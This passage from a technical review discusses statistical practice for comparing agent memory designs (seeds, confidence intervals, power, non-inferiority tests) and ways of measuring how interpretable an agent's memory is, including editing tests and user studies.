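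Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossover in a real comparison of two text classifiers. The simpler one did better with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network did better with more. Readers can rarely make this calculation themselves. Of fifty papers they sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

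### Fixed settings across tasks

Researchers can also choose one set of hyperparameter values for each agent and keep it for every task, so that they can't pick the best-scoring values separately for each one. In the 2022 HELM study, Paischer and colleagues chose separate values for each of six MiniGrid tasks, and the best value of one hyperparameter, β, ranged from 1 to 100. HELM could therefore have benefited from the best-of-many effect on each of the six tasks.

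*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* uses fixed settings for both DreamerV3 and its main baseline, an agent trained with the common algorithm PPO. The researchers took a high-quality PPO implementation, tuned its learning rate and two other settings, and compared it with a highly tuned published version on one benchmark. Their baseline matched or slightly beat the published version, which is good evidence that it wasn't weak.

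Fixed settings also have a drawback, because good values may not transfer between tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a simulated car whose settings worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking. Parallel parking needed a different learning rate, larger batches and longer training for the car to do similarly well. If fixed settings suit one memory better than another, the comparison is still biased. They therefore work best when each agent has its own settings, tuned on different tasks from those used for testing.

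### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

A combination can also win because it suits the particular seeds used in the search. Eimer and colleagues recommend the following procedure for every agent, including the baselines:

1. Set aside one group of seeds for tuning and another for testing.
2. Choose the hyperparameters and their ranges, the search method, the budget and the score to optimise.
3. Run the search on the tuning seeds only.
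4. Train the winning combination again on the test seeds and report those results.

They show why the last step matters on Acrobot. In this task the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and a lower score is better. Settings that one automated tool chose with a single seed averaged 71 during tuning and 341 on ten new seeds. Random search overfitted less. Its average rose from 78 to 137 with one tuning seed, and only from 88 to 99 with three. More tuning seeds did not reliably help the automated tool, so testing on new seeds is necessary even after a careful search.

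In the 2022 HELM study, Paischer and colleagues chose settings using 5 seeds and reported MiniGrid results over 30. Even if all 5 tuning seeds were among the 30, they would make up only a sixth of the average. Semantic HELM's Psychlab result averages 5 seeds, so reusing tuning seeds there could affect the whole result.

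## Variation between training runs

Two copies of the same agent, trained on the same task with the same settings, can finish with very different scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one agent ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test put the probability of a difference at least this large between equal agents at *p* = 0.0016. That figure is probably too small, because the test covered whole learning curves, and neighbouring points on a curve are closely related. Still, if the lower-scoring group had been labelled "readable memory" and the other "black box", the experiment would have wrongly suggested that readable memory reduces performance.

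### Where the differences come from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists sources of randomness, including the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions, the order of the training examples and small irregularities in how graphics cards do arithmetic. The resulting differences between runs can grow because the agent learns from its own behaviour. In the MiniGrid corridor, the agent in one run may happen to choose the matching object a few times early on, which strengthens whatever distinction its memory already made between a ball and a key. In another run, this may happen a million steps later or never. On tasks that depend on memory, agents can therefore score near perfect in some runs and near chance in others.

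A published average can vary for three reasons, each with its own remedy:

- **Seeds.** Training again produces a different agent. Only more training runs reduce this uncertainty.
- **Test episodes.** A single trained agent does better in some episodes than in others. *Let's Play Again* (2019) calls such an agent a "seeded model" and studies its variability separately from that of training. More test episodes help here.
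- **Tasks.** A different selection of tasks would give a different average, however many seeds and episodes the researchers use.

If researchers train an agent *n* times and test each run on *m* fresh episodes, the variance of the average score is

σ²(seeds) ÷ *n* + σ²(episodes) ÷ (*n* × *m*)

Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Testing each run on 100 episodes, with a success rate near 50%, adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. With five seeds, the standard error of the average is √(64 ÷ 5 + 25 ÷ 5) = 4.2 points. Testing each run on 10,000 episodes reduces this only to 3.6, while training ten runs reduces it to 3.0. Paischer and colleagues scored their Avalon agents on 1,000 test worlds, which removes most of the test noise but doesn't reduce the variation between seeds.

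### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The *standard error* measures the uncertainty of an average. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of how many there are. Reveron-Fonseca's 30 LSTM runs averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so the standard error is 8.7 ÷ √30 = 1.6 points. With five runs it would have been 3.9 points.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that contains the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. For roughly normal scores, it is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The multiple comes from Student's *t*-distribution and depends on the number of runs: 2.05 for 30 runs, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. The LSTM's interval is therefore about 81% to 87%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also gives a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, which uses a multiple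 of 1.96 for any number of runs. With five runs, that interval is 29% too narrow.

The *bootstrap* does not assume a normal distribution. It draws a new set of scores at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

Researchers disagree about when to use the bootstrap. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it as the default for most comparisons, but warns that it generally needs more data. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer simulated thousands of comparisons between equally good agents. The bootstrap test found false differences so often with small samples that they say it should "never be used" with fewer than 50 runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge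 of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues favour the bootstrap for averages over many tasks, but found its confidence intervals too narrow with three runs per task.

The *t* interval is safer than a bootstrap interval for a single task with the three to five runs common in this literature. A bootstrap interval for the mean of five normally distributed scores is typically about 37% narrower than it should be.

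### The interquartile mean

A few extreme runs can dominate an ordinary average. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes the usual version, which pools the runs from all seeds and tasks before dropping any. Agarwal and colleagues found that the interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median to give a similarly precise estimate.

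The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of runs, can give a misleading comparison when some runs fail. Suppose a black-box agent scores 95 in six runs and 50 in the other two, while a readable agent scores 93 in all eight. The readable agent's interquartile mean is 2 points lower than the black-box agent's (93 versus 95), but its ordinary mean is 9.25 points higher (93 versus 83.75). Someone who can train several agents and keep the best may prefer the interquartile mean, but someone who can train only one needs to know about the failures.

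Pooling scores across tasks can hide failure on an entire task. With six tasks and 30 seeds per task, the interquartile mean drops the lowest 45 of the 180 scores. If an agent with readable memory failed every run of one task, all 30 of those scores could be among those dropped.

### Seed counts in the main studies

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper in Henderson and colleagues' review used five seeds or fewer. Most of the main studies of readable memory also use five or fewer.

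| Study and task | Training runs per agent | Published spread |
|---|---|---|
| Koul and colleagues, Atari | One score per game and code size | None |
| Paischer and colleagues, MiniGrid and MiniWorld | 30 | 95% bootstrap interval |
| Paischer and colleagues, Psychlab | 5 | 95% bootstrap interval |
| Lidayan and colleagues, ColBench | 5 | Standard error |
| Lidayan and colleagues, Combination Lock and question lists | 3 | Standard error |
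| Feng and colleagues, main comparison | 5 | None |
| Feng and colleagues, Llama models | 1 | None |

Semantic HELM's best result, on Psychlab, is an interquartile mean of five runs, which averages only the middle two or three. With so few runs, its bootstrap interval is probably too narrow. Paischer and colleagues also ran Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two agents' scores to vary by different amounts, with a significance threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.05. That test is better suited to five runs, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

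Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their averages alone can't establish statistical significance. In their controlled comparison on the ALFWorld household tasks, the latent memory led the best text memory by 8.0 points. If each figure averages five runs and both agents vary equally, the 95% confidence interval for this difference excludes zero only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 5.5 points. Under the same assumptions, the limit for the 15.9-point lead on questions about long conversations is about 11 points.

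### The ColBench figures

Lidayan and colleagues publish enough to calculate intervals for their own comparisons. On ColBench, where the agent questions a simulated user and then writes code, the full-history agent passed 0.519 of the tests with a standard error of 0.019. The agent with graded summaries passed 0.479 with a standard error of 0.009. The loss is 0.040, and its standard error is

√(0.019² + 0.009²) = 0.021

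Welch's method also adjusts the *t*-distribution for the unequal variation. Its degrees of freedom, which set the multiple, are

(0.019² + 0.009²)² ÷ (0.019⁴ ÷ 4 + 0.009⁴ ÷ 4) = 5.7

where each 4 is the number of seeds minus one. The multiple is then 2.48, and the 95% interval runs from 0.040 − 0.052 to 0.040 + 0.052, or about −0.01 to 0.09.

The table repeats this for other comparisons with the full-history agent. A positive number means the summaries did worse. The Combination Lock intervals are rough because the published standard errors have only one digit.

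| Task and memory | Seeds per agent | Loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench, ungraded summaries | 5 | 0.064 of tests | 0.005 to 0.123 |
| ColBench, graded summaries | 5 | 0.040 of tests | −0.012 to 0.092 |
| Combination Lock, ungraded summaries | 3 | 1.1 wrong guesses | 0.4 to 1.8 |
| Combination Lock, graded summaries | 3 | −0.7 wrong guesses | −2.1 to 0.7 |
| 8 questions, summaries | 3 | 0.35 answers | −0.04 to 0.74 |
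| 16 questions, summaries with length penalty | 3 | 0.18 answers | −0.9 to 1.3 |

For ungraded summaries on ColBench, the interval excludes zero, which supports the claim that they lowered performance. The size of the loss is much less certain and could be anywhere from 1% to 24% of the full-history agent's score. For graded summaries, the data don't show whether there was a loss, since they are consistent with anything from a slight gain to an 18% loss.

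The benefit of grading on this measure is uncertain, even though the loss is significant without grading and not significant with it. The two summarising agents differ by only 0.024, with an interval of about −0.02 to 0.07. The apparent 7% lead over full history on Combination Lock is also uncertain. The 13% loss on eight questions is borderline, because its interval just includes zero.

### How many seeds would be enough

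*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a test at the 5% level, the approximate number of seeds per agent is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations between runs. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. On ColBench, the standard deviations are 0.019 × √5 = 0.042 for full history and 0.009 × √5 = 0.020 for graded summaries. Detecting a loss of 0.040 therefore takes about 11 seeds per agent, or 12 after allowing for the use of the *t*-distribution.

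With the five seeds that Lidayan and colleagues used, the chance of detecting the loss is only about one in three. The observed loss has to exceed roughly 0.052 to be statistically significant, so if the true loss is 0.040, nearly every significant result from an experiment of this size will be an overestimate.

Twelve seeds is only a rough guide, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs can easily be wrong by half. A true loss of 0.020 would require four times as many seeds. Colas and colleagues found similar requirements in simulations, with close to 20 runs per agent needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation and more than 50 to detect half of one.

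The extra runs would not have taken very long for the summarising agent. Lidayan and colleagues report that each run with graded summaries took about 12 hours on four A100 graphics cards, so seven more would have taken about three and a half days.

### Testing for an acceptable loss

Lidayan and colleagues write that their summaries with a length penalty had "no significant gap" to full history on 16 questions. The interval for that comparison runs from a gain of 0.9 correct answers to a loss of 1.3, and a loss of 1.3 would be about a third of the full-history agent's 3.63. A nonsignificant difference can therefore be consistent with a large loss as well as with no loss. Fewer seeds make a nonsignificant result more likely, so researchers who want to report no loss can do so most easily with a small experiment.

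A *non-inferiority test* removes this advantage. Medical researchers use it to check whether a new treatment is nearly as good as the standard one. Before the experiment, they set a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. A small experiment gives a wide interval, which makes passing harder.

If a designer had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.05 on ColBench, about a tenth of the full-history score, both graded and ungraded summaries would fail, because their intervals extend to 0.092 and 0.123 respectively. With a margin of 0.10, only the graded summaries would pass. Choosing 0.10 now would defeat the purpose of the test, because the upper limit of 0.092 is already known.

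The margin should depend on how much readability matters in the application and how much memory improves performance. For instance, a designer might accept losing a fifth of memory's benefit. ColBench has no published score for an agent without memory, so nobody can yet express its margin as a share of that benefit.

The number of seeds needed depends on the gap between the true loss and the margin. At ColBench's level of noise, with a margin of 0.05 and 80% power, about 9 seeds per agent would be enough if the true loss were zero, about 21 if it were 0.02, and more than 170 if it were 0.04.

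Some results would pass a strict margin. The interval that Chittepu and colleagues give for their program-kept record excludes a loss of more than 1.8 percentage points, so the record would have met a margin of 2 points if someone had set one beforehand. An agent can also pass despite a real loss, as it would if the interval for the loss ran from 0.01 to 0.03 and the margin were 0.05.

### Pairing

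Comparing agents in matched pairs can reduce the number of observations needed. If two sets of scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of *r*, their paired differences have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − *r*)). With *r* = 0.8, this is 0.63σ, compared with 1.41σ without pairing, so the comparison needs a fifth as many observations.

Training runs don't usually form such pairs. Colas and colleagues treat them as unpaired, since giving two different networks the same seed doesn't make their training alike. Converted memories are an exception, because each finite-state machine can be paired with the network it came from. Researchers could train ten networks, convert each one and calculate the drop in task performance for each pair.

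Koul and colleagues' Atari results don't measure variation between training runs. Their four Space Invaders machines lost between 390 and 780 points, but all came from networks with the same reported score of 1,820, apparently a single trained network. The range shows how much the conversion varied with code size, but not whether another training run would have produced a network that was easier to convert.

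### Several tasks

Testing more tasks raises the chance of a false positive. If a readable memory does not affect performance on any of five tasks, and researchers test each one independently at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Holm correction, a common remedy, multiplies the smallest of the five *p*-values by 5, the next smallest by 4, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant.

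Reporting only the largest loss causes a similar problem. In Lidayan and colleagues' untrained comparison, each model's headline loss is its worst result on five tasks. With a standard error of about 11 points on each difference, the worst of five results would average a loss of about 13 points even if there were no real loss on any task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's headline loss of 17% is not far from that.

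For an average over tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task and recalculates the overall average each time. Every task therefore appears in every sample, so the interval reflects random variation between training runs on these tasks but does not measure how the agent would do on others.

### Repeated runs of language-model agents

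An agent that uses a language model without further training has no training seed, but its results still vary between runs because the model samples its output. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports two runs of the same agent on the same games. The score rose from 47.6% to 88.6% on one game and fell from 94.0% to 48.0% on another. These two changes largely cancelled, so the average score over the seven games completed in both runs changed by 0.2 points. The standard error of that average change, calculated from the seven differences, is about 10 points, so the small change is not good evidence of reproducibility.

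Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) used a better design for such experiments in *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They compared three memory systems with an agent that had no memory on 40 shopping tasks, each with six dependent steps. They ran every combination three times with each of three language models, for 1,440 results in total. They labelled the three repeats differently but didn't pass the labels to the models as seeds, so nobody could reproduce a run exactly.

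The 1,440 results are not independent, since repeating a task three times gives little information about other tasks. Waseem and colleagues therefore averaged the scores across repeats, then across models, and compared 40 pairs of task averages. The memory system Mem0 raised the share of steps completed from 0.238 to 0.316, and another system, Acontext, raised it by 0.023.

Their paper is inconsistent about whether Acontext's gain is significant. The abstract describes it as not significant after correction, but the results section gives a corrected *p*-value of 0.0125. The published effect size supports the results section. The average paired difference is 0.41 standard deviations. With 40 tasks, that gives *t* = 0.41 × √40 = 2.6 and a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 0.005 to 0.041. The gain is therefore probably real, but it may be tiny.

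These intervals apply to other tasks of the same kind, run with the same three models. Mem0's gain was 0.165 with GPT-5.5 and 0.072 with Claude Opus 4.8, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better with it than without. Running more tasks would make the estimate of the average gain more precise, but a designer still would not know what to expect from a fourth model.

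## Measuring how interpretable a memory is

Whether a five-point loss in performance is acceptable depends on what the designer gets in return. Most studies of readable memory measure the loss, but they only assert the benefit or show it with a few examples. Three of the designs described earlier illustrate the problem.

Paischer and colleagues call Semantic HELM's memory human-readable and suggest using it to check whether the agent has stored crucial information. This check would fail in the corridor task, where the memory records the ball as "miner". An engineer who searched the log for "ball" might conclude that the agent had missed it, even though the agent was about to make the correct turn. The agent can turn correctly with inaccurate words as long as the two objects get different ones. The words were mostly sensible for more realistic images, but the evidence is a set of sample images.

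In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh and colleagues report that they could learn little from the minimal machines that Koul and colleagues had used to explain agents. Minimisation can merge states that a person would see as different. In Pong, for example, four screens that look quite different led into the same state. A minimal machine can still show whether an agent uses its memory at all, but Danesh and colleagues found it a poor starting point for more detailed analysis.

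Lidayan and colleagues judged the belief states in ABBEL interpretable "by inspection". They had designed the system and could compare each belief state with the full record of the game. In the same inspection, they found false memories that a reader without that record could easily have mistaken for facts.

### Definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as being able to explain or present something so that humans understand it. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) quote this definition in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. The definition doesn't specify who the humans are or what they need to understand.

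Lipton (2018) discusses a narrower idea called *simulatability*, which is whether a person can work out what a model will do. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distinguish two versions of it, how hard it is to reproduce the computation behind a single decision and how hard it is to read the whole policy. The two can differ a lot for a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, because a person follows only one branch to find an action but has to read every branch to know the whole tree.

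An agent's memory can contain false information, and the agent can ignore what the memory contains. A memory can therefore be easy to read and still give a wrong idea of what the agent will do.

### Size

The easiest measure is a count of states, words or bytes. It requires no participants, but it can favour the less understandable design. On Acrobot, the pendulum task, Danesh and colleagues compared a minimal three-state machine with a four-state machine that they had simplified by pruning. The two performed almost equally well. The researchers could explain the four-state machine, which pushes in one direction until the lower link stops rising, then pushes the other way, and repeats this until the swing is high enough. After several attempts, they still couldn't describe how the three-state machine worked. One likely reason is that it distinguished 11 observations, while the four-state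 machine distinguished only three. Counting observations instead of states would have reversed the ranking.

A count of states also leaves out the rules for moving between them. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) points out that these rules take up more space than the rules for choosing actions. Koul and colleagues' minimal machine for Breakout had 8 states and therefore 8 actions to read, but its 30 observations allowed up to 240 transitions.

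Word counts have a similar weakness. When Lidayan and colleagues trained their model with graded summaries on ColBench, its belief states became longer because they held more useful information. If shorter memories were scored as more interpretable, these longer belief states would score worse, and an empty memory would score best.

### Time to trace a decision

Researchers can also time how long a person takes to work out one action. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 people a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network, each trained to balance a pole on a cart, and timed them as they traced by hand what each model would do in five situations.

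A fast and correct trace shows that a person can carry out the rules, but not that they understand them. Tracing time also hardly depends on the size of a finite-state machine, because each step is one lookup in a table. Danesh and colleagues' Lunar Lander machine with 1,389 states would take about as many lookups per decision as its minimal version with 19. Each lookup also requires a code for the current observation, which a neural network computes, so a person can trace the table but not the whole decision.

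### Policy size and running time as proxies

Kohler and colleagues compare policies by size and time, without human participants. They started with trained neural networks for 16 tasks, including pole balancing, simulated robots and Atari games. They then trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate these networks. These policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and very small neural networks.

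Before measuring a policy, they rewrote it as a plain Python program with every arithmetic step written out in order, which they call *unfolding*. They used the time the program took to choose an action as a proxy for how hard it is to trace one decision, and its length in bytes as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same score even when one had many more parameters than another, because optimised library code hid the extra work.

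Kohler and colleagues checked the proxies against earlier findings in three ways:

- Measured by running time, trees came out as more interpretable than neural networks. This agrees with user studies in which people found trees easier to understand.
- Measured by size, neural networks could come out ahead of trees with a similar number of parameters. This agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree.
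- Neural networks that scored as more interpretable also took less time to verify formally, which means proving that a network never takes a given action in a given range of situations.

These checks are fairly weak. The two proxies give different results for trees and networks, and each difference matches an earlier claim, so earlier claims could also have given some support to the opposite result on either proxy. Participants in the user studies read other models, not these programs. A stronger test would have people read a sample of the programs and measure whether bytes or seconds predict their mistakes.

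The trade-off between performance and interpretability varied by task. On Lunar Lander, policies could be made more interpretable up to a point without reducing return, and a small neural network gave the best trade-off. On Pong, a tree gave the best trade-off, and only policies above a certain level of interpretability solved the game. None of the simple policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state consists of 180 numbers. Kohler and colleagues conclude that no type of policy is best on every task.

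### Applying the proxies to memory

None of these policies has a memory. Before the method could measure one, the program would need to include the rule that updates the memory as well as the rule that picks an action. The tasks would also have to require memory, which rules out Pong and probably most of the others.

Deciding which parts of the agent to include in the measurement is harder. Semantic HELM's log is a short list of words, but the agent's actions also depend on CLIP and a language model. The log alone would rank near the top for interpretability, while the whole agent, written out as plain arithmetic, would rank among the least interpretable ever measured. Both figures are defensible, so a study would have to report them separately.

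The time measure would have to cover more than one step, because someone who wants to know why an agent turned left may have to go back to the step at which it wrote the relevant note. Kohler and colleagues also added up running time over whole episodes, which didn't change their trade-offs, but their agents had no memory, so there were no earlier notes to trace back to.

With these changes, researchers could train the same design at several memory sizes and plot return against each measure to get a trade-off curve. The finite-state controllers of Hudák and colleagues would suit this well because the designer chooses the number of memory nodes directly.

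### Predicting the agent's next action

Researchers can also test simulatability on people. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 participants saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and had to infer which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust ratings. But every participant saw the same tree, with no other model or tree-free condition for comparison. People can guess many moves in Ms. Pac-Man from the screen alone, so even high accuracy would not show how much the tree helped.

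People can also predict well without understanding. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) asked participants how they had made their predictions. Some had just looked for the earlier example that most resembled the new one and copied its action.

A prediction test for memory should change only the memory and keep the current view the same. In the corridor, participants could see a ball on the left and a key on the right, read a log that contains either "miner" or "narrow", and predict which way the agent will turn. Newcomers would presumably score little better than the 50% expected from guessing. After a few rounds with feedback, they could learn that "miner" means a turn towards the ball and predict perfectly. The score would then measure practice with a code more than the readability of the words, so a study should report first attempts separately.

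Asking people for their opinion is easier but less informative. For *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 19 AI experts chose the most interpretable of four policies, but were told they did not have to read the policies carefully. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings reveal only users' opinions, and they recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent. Tambwekar and colleagues collected both kinds of data on trees, text and programs, and concluded that users need both trees and text.

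### Accuracy of the contents

If a simulator or a full record supplies the truth, researchers can check the memory against it. The program that Lidayan and colleagues used to grade belief states in Combination Lock could do this, but its all-or-nothing method gives a small slip the same score as a complete invention. It would be better to count false and missing entries separately, though even these counts can be misleading. In the Mastermind game where DeepSeek R1 invented feedback, its belief state listed two of the three codes that were still possible. The list had no false entries and was 67% complete, but the missing code was the answer.

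Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a memory is useful to a reader. Gemini 2.5 Pro's word-for-word notes in Twenty Questions were accurate but saved a reader no effort. Semantic HELM, by contrast, would score close to zero in the corridor even though its two words distinguish the ball from the key. For finite-state machines, accuracy can't be measured until someone has given each state a meaning. The measure then tests that person's labels as much as the machine.

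### Whether another reader can use the memory

A memory that holds everything needed for a task should also work for someone who didn't write it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) applies this idea by giving one model another model's memory to grade the difficulty of household tasks. A task is of medium difficulty if the small model Llama-8B fails with its own memory but succeeds with one from GPT-4o, and hard if it fails with both. On a medium task, the problem is therefore in the small model's own memory, while on a hard task the model may be unable to use a good memory.

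*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) traces errors in personal assistants in a similar way. If the necessary information can't be recovered from the stored memory, the error is in writing. If it is in the store but not in the entries the system retrieved, the error is in retrieval. If the agent received the information and still chose wrongly, the error is in action.

The result depends on who or what reads the memory. A language model may answer from general knowledge, so the test needs a control reader that sees no memory. A trained network can also extract information from memories that people can't read. In Ding and colleagues' experiment with replayed actions, a trained network did far better with LAMB's vectors than with PABU's readable notes. A claim about human readability therefore has to be tested with a person reading the memory.

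### Editing the memory

None of these measures shows whether the agent uses what its memory contains. Researchers can test that by changing the memory and watching whether the agent's behaviour changes.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran many such tests on agents that learn from earlier tasks, using four agent designs, 13 language models and nine sets of tasks. The agents' memories held raw records of successful attempts, condensed model-written lessons from past attempts, or both. Zhao and colleagues emptied these texts, replaced them with irrelevant ones, shuffled the steps in the records, and corrupted the lessons or replaced them with strings of symbols such as "%$#&".

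Emptying or replacing the raw records usually lowered performance substantially. Changing the lessons usually made little difference, even for ReasoningBank, an agent that had no raw records. Removing the lessons lowered its score on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols hardly lowered it. The score depended more on having some text there than on the text's content. A person who read the lessons to find out why the agent acted as it did would therefore often have been misled.

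Larger models performed better but didn't rely on the content of the lessons any more than smaller ones did. Zhao and colleagues found several possible reasons: many lessons were too vague to guide an action, the models gave more weight to the current task than to retrieved text, and some tasks hardly needed a memory. On two sets of 100 factual questions each, scores stayed at 62–65% and 43–48% whatever happened to the records or the lessons, although a test of this size could have missed a moderate effect.

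These results may not carry over to notes about the current task. An agent can easily ignore general advice, but if it has discarded its history, its notes are its only record of what it has already done. Chittepu and colleagues' agent nearly always failed when they hid which objects were clean, so it was using that part of its record. Zhao and colleagues also looked mainly at performance, so they could have missed cases where an edited lesson changed an agent's actions but not whether it succeeded.

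A good editing test also includes changes that should have no effect. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, scores an agent as

P(correct action after a decisive edit) − P(changed action after an irrelevant edit)

An agent that takes the right new action after 90% of decisive edits and changes its action after 10% of irrelevant ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that ignores its memory and never changes its action scores 0. One that picks at random from Jia's six possible actions scores 1/6 − 5/6, or about −0.67, so erratic behaviour isn't mistaken for sensitivity to memory.

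In one of Jia's experiments, removing the decisive information lowered a model's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. This dependence is much stronger than Zhao and colleagues found, but the tasks were also much simpler. In a related experiment, the decisive text contained the code for the correct action. When that text came from a different event, one model still followed it 96% of the time, and another did so 53% of the time. Following the memory is not always a good sign, because an agent may also follow entries that are wrong.

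Other experiments suggest that a correct belief doesn't guarantee a matching action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap between beliefs and actions even when the model has stated the belief. In a grid world, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing a model's written reasoning strongly redirected its preferred action, while editing a related hidden representation had much less effect. This suggests that editing text is the better way to change what a model does, though the edited text was reasoning and not stored memory.

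Danesh and colleagues also run an editing test when they prune Atari machines, because they remove a choice and measure the score. In Pong, the choice made no difference to the score, yet their analysis of the network's attention pointed to the ball and the tips of the paddles. A reader would naturally conclude from that analysis that the agent was tracking the ball. They compare such an agent to a driver who picks one of two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. Milani and colleagues warn more generally that a plausible but invalid explanation can increase trust without good reason.

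A memory can pass an editing test without being readable. If someone swapped "miner" and "narrow" in Semantic HELM's log, the agent would probably turn the other way. That would prove that the words affect its behavior, but they would be just as misleading to a reader. Black-box vectors can pass the test too. A failure can also be hard to interpret, because an edit may produce text unlike anything the agent saw in training, and unfamiliar text alone can disrupt an agent, as it did with Yardımcı's robot.

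### A user study of memory in coding agents

User studies of agent memory are rare. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, ran one with 132 people who built two web applications with a coding agent, over two sessions each. The participants worked with one of three kinds of memory, with 44 people in each group:

- **Automatic.** The agent stored up to 50 entries by itself. Participants could read a summary and ask for changes.
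- **Shared file.** Participants and the agent both edited a plain text file, which the agent received in full at every turn.
- **MemoSync.** The agent proposed entries for participants to approve or edit, and showed which ones it was using.

After each session, participants saw every stored entry and rated how well it matched what they wanted the agent to remember, how completely they thought the agent remembered it, and how much it had affected the code. Zhang and colleagues compared the last rating with a language model's assessment of the finished code.

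| Memory | Knowledge of what the agent stored | Match with what participants wanted | Error in judging an entry's effect (5-point scale) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 87.1% | 77.6% | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Shared file | 76.2% | 66.2% | 0.38 | 51.1% |
| MemoSync | 93.6% | 88.0% | 0.19 | 59.8% |

The shared file was the easiest of the three to open and read, but participants who used it knew least about what the agent had stored. The file kept growing, and Zhang and colleagues think people lost track of it. In a separate week-long trial, one developer said a memory file from earlier work had more than 2,000 lines and was almost impossible to review. MemoSync users looked at their memory about 70 times over the four sessions, compared with 7 to 9 times in the other groups, and reported no greater workload. How often an interface prompts people to look may therefore matter as much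 as the memory's format.

The knowledge score is flawed because the agent had stored every entry in the questionnaire. The correct rating was therefore always 5 out of 5, and someone who believed that the agent remembered everything would have scored 100%. Adding some entries that the agent hadn't stored would show whether people can tell stored entries from missing ones.

The task scores don't isolate the effect of readability either, because the three systems also stored different information and gave it to the agent in different ways. The shared file beat the automatic memory on task score despite doing worse on knowledge, perhaps because it had no length limit and kept more technical detail. Because of these differences among the systems, MemoSync's lead of 9 to 12 points can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

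### When the measures disagree

The shared file and the automatic memory show that a ranking can depend on the measure. An invented example with three text memories makes the possibilities clearer.

| Memory | Words to read | Correct predictions of the next action | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of keywords | 10 | 60% | 5 points |
| Short notes | 60 | 90% | 5 points |
| Long notes | 200 | 85% | 5 points |

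The keywords rank first and the short notes second when interpretability is measured by length, but the short notes rank first and the keywords last when it is measured by prediction. Researchers who reported only one measure could therefore recommend either design, and those who chose the measure after seeing the results could pick the one that favored their own design.

The short notes *dominate* the long ones because they take less reading, allow better predictions and reduce task performance no more than the long ones do. On these three criteria, there is no reason to choose the long notes. A designer can discard dominated options without deciding how many words of reading a correct prediction is worth. The remaining options form the trade-off curve, and choosing among them does require that decision.

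Adding measures makes domination rarer. If the long notes cost only 3 points of performance, they would be back in contention.

### One standard metric or task-specific tests

A single standard metric would make results comparable across papers and stop researchers from picking the measure that suits them. Milani and colleagues call for shared benchmarks, as do Gyevnar and Towers. A metric that a program can compute would also save human effort. A program can measure 40,000 policies by size and time, while Zhang and colleagues needed 132 participants for about two hours each to test just three memories.

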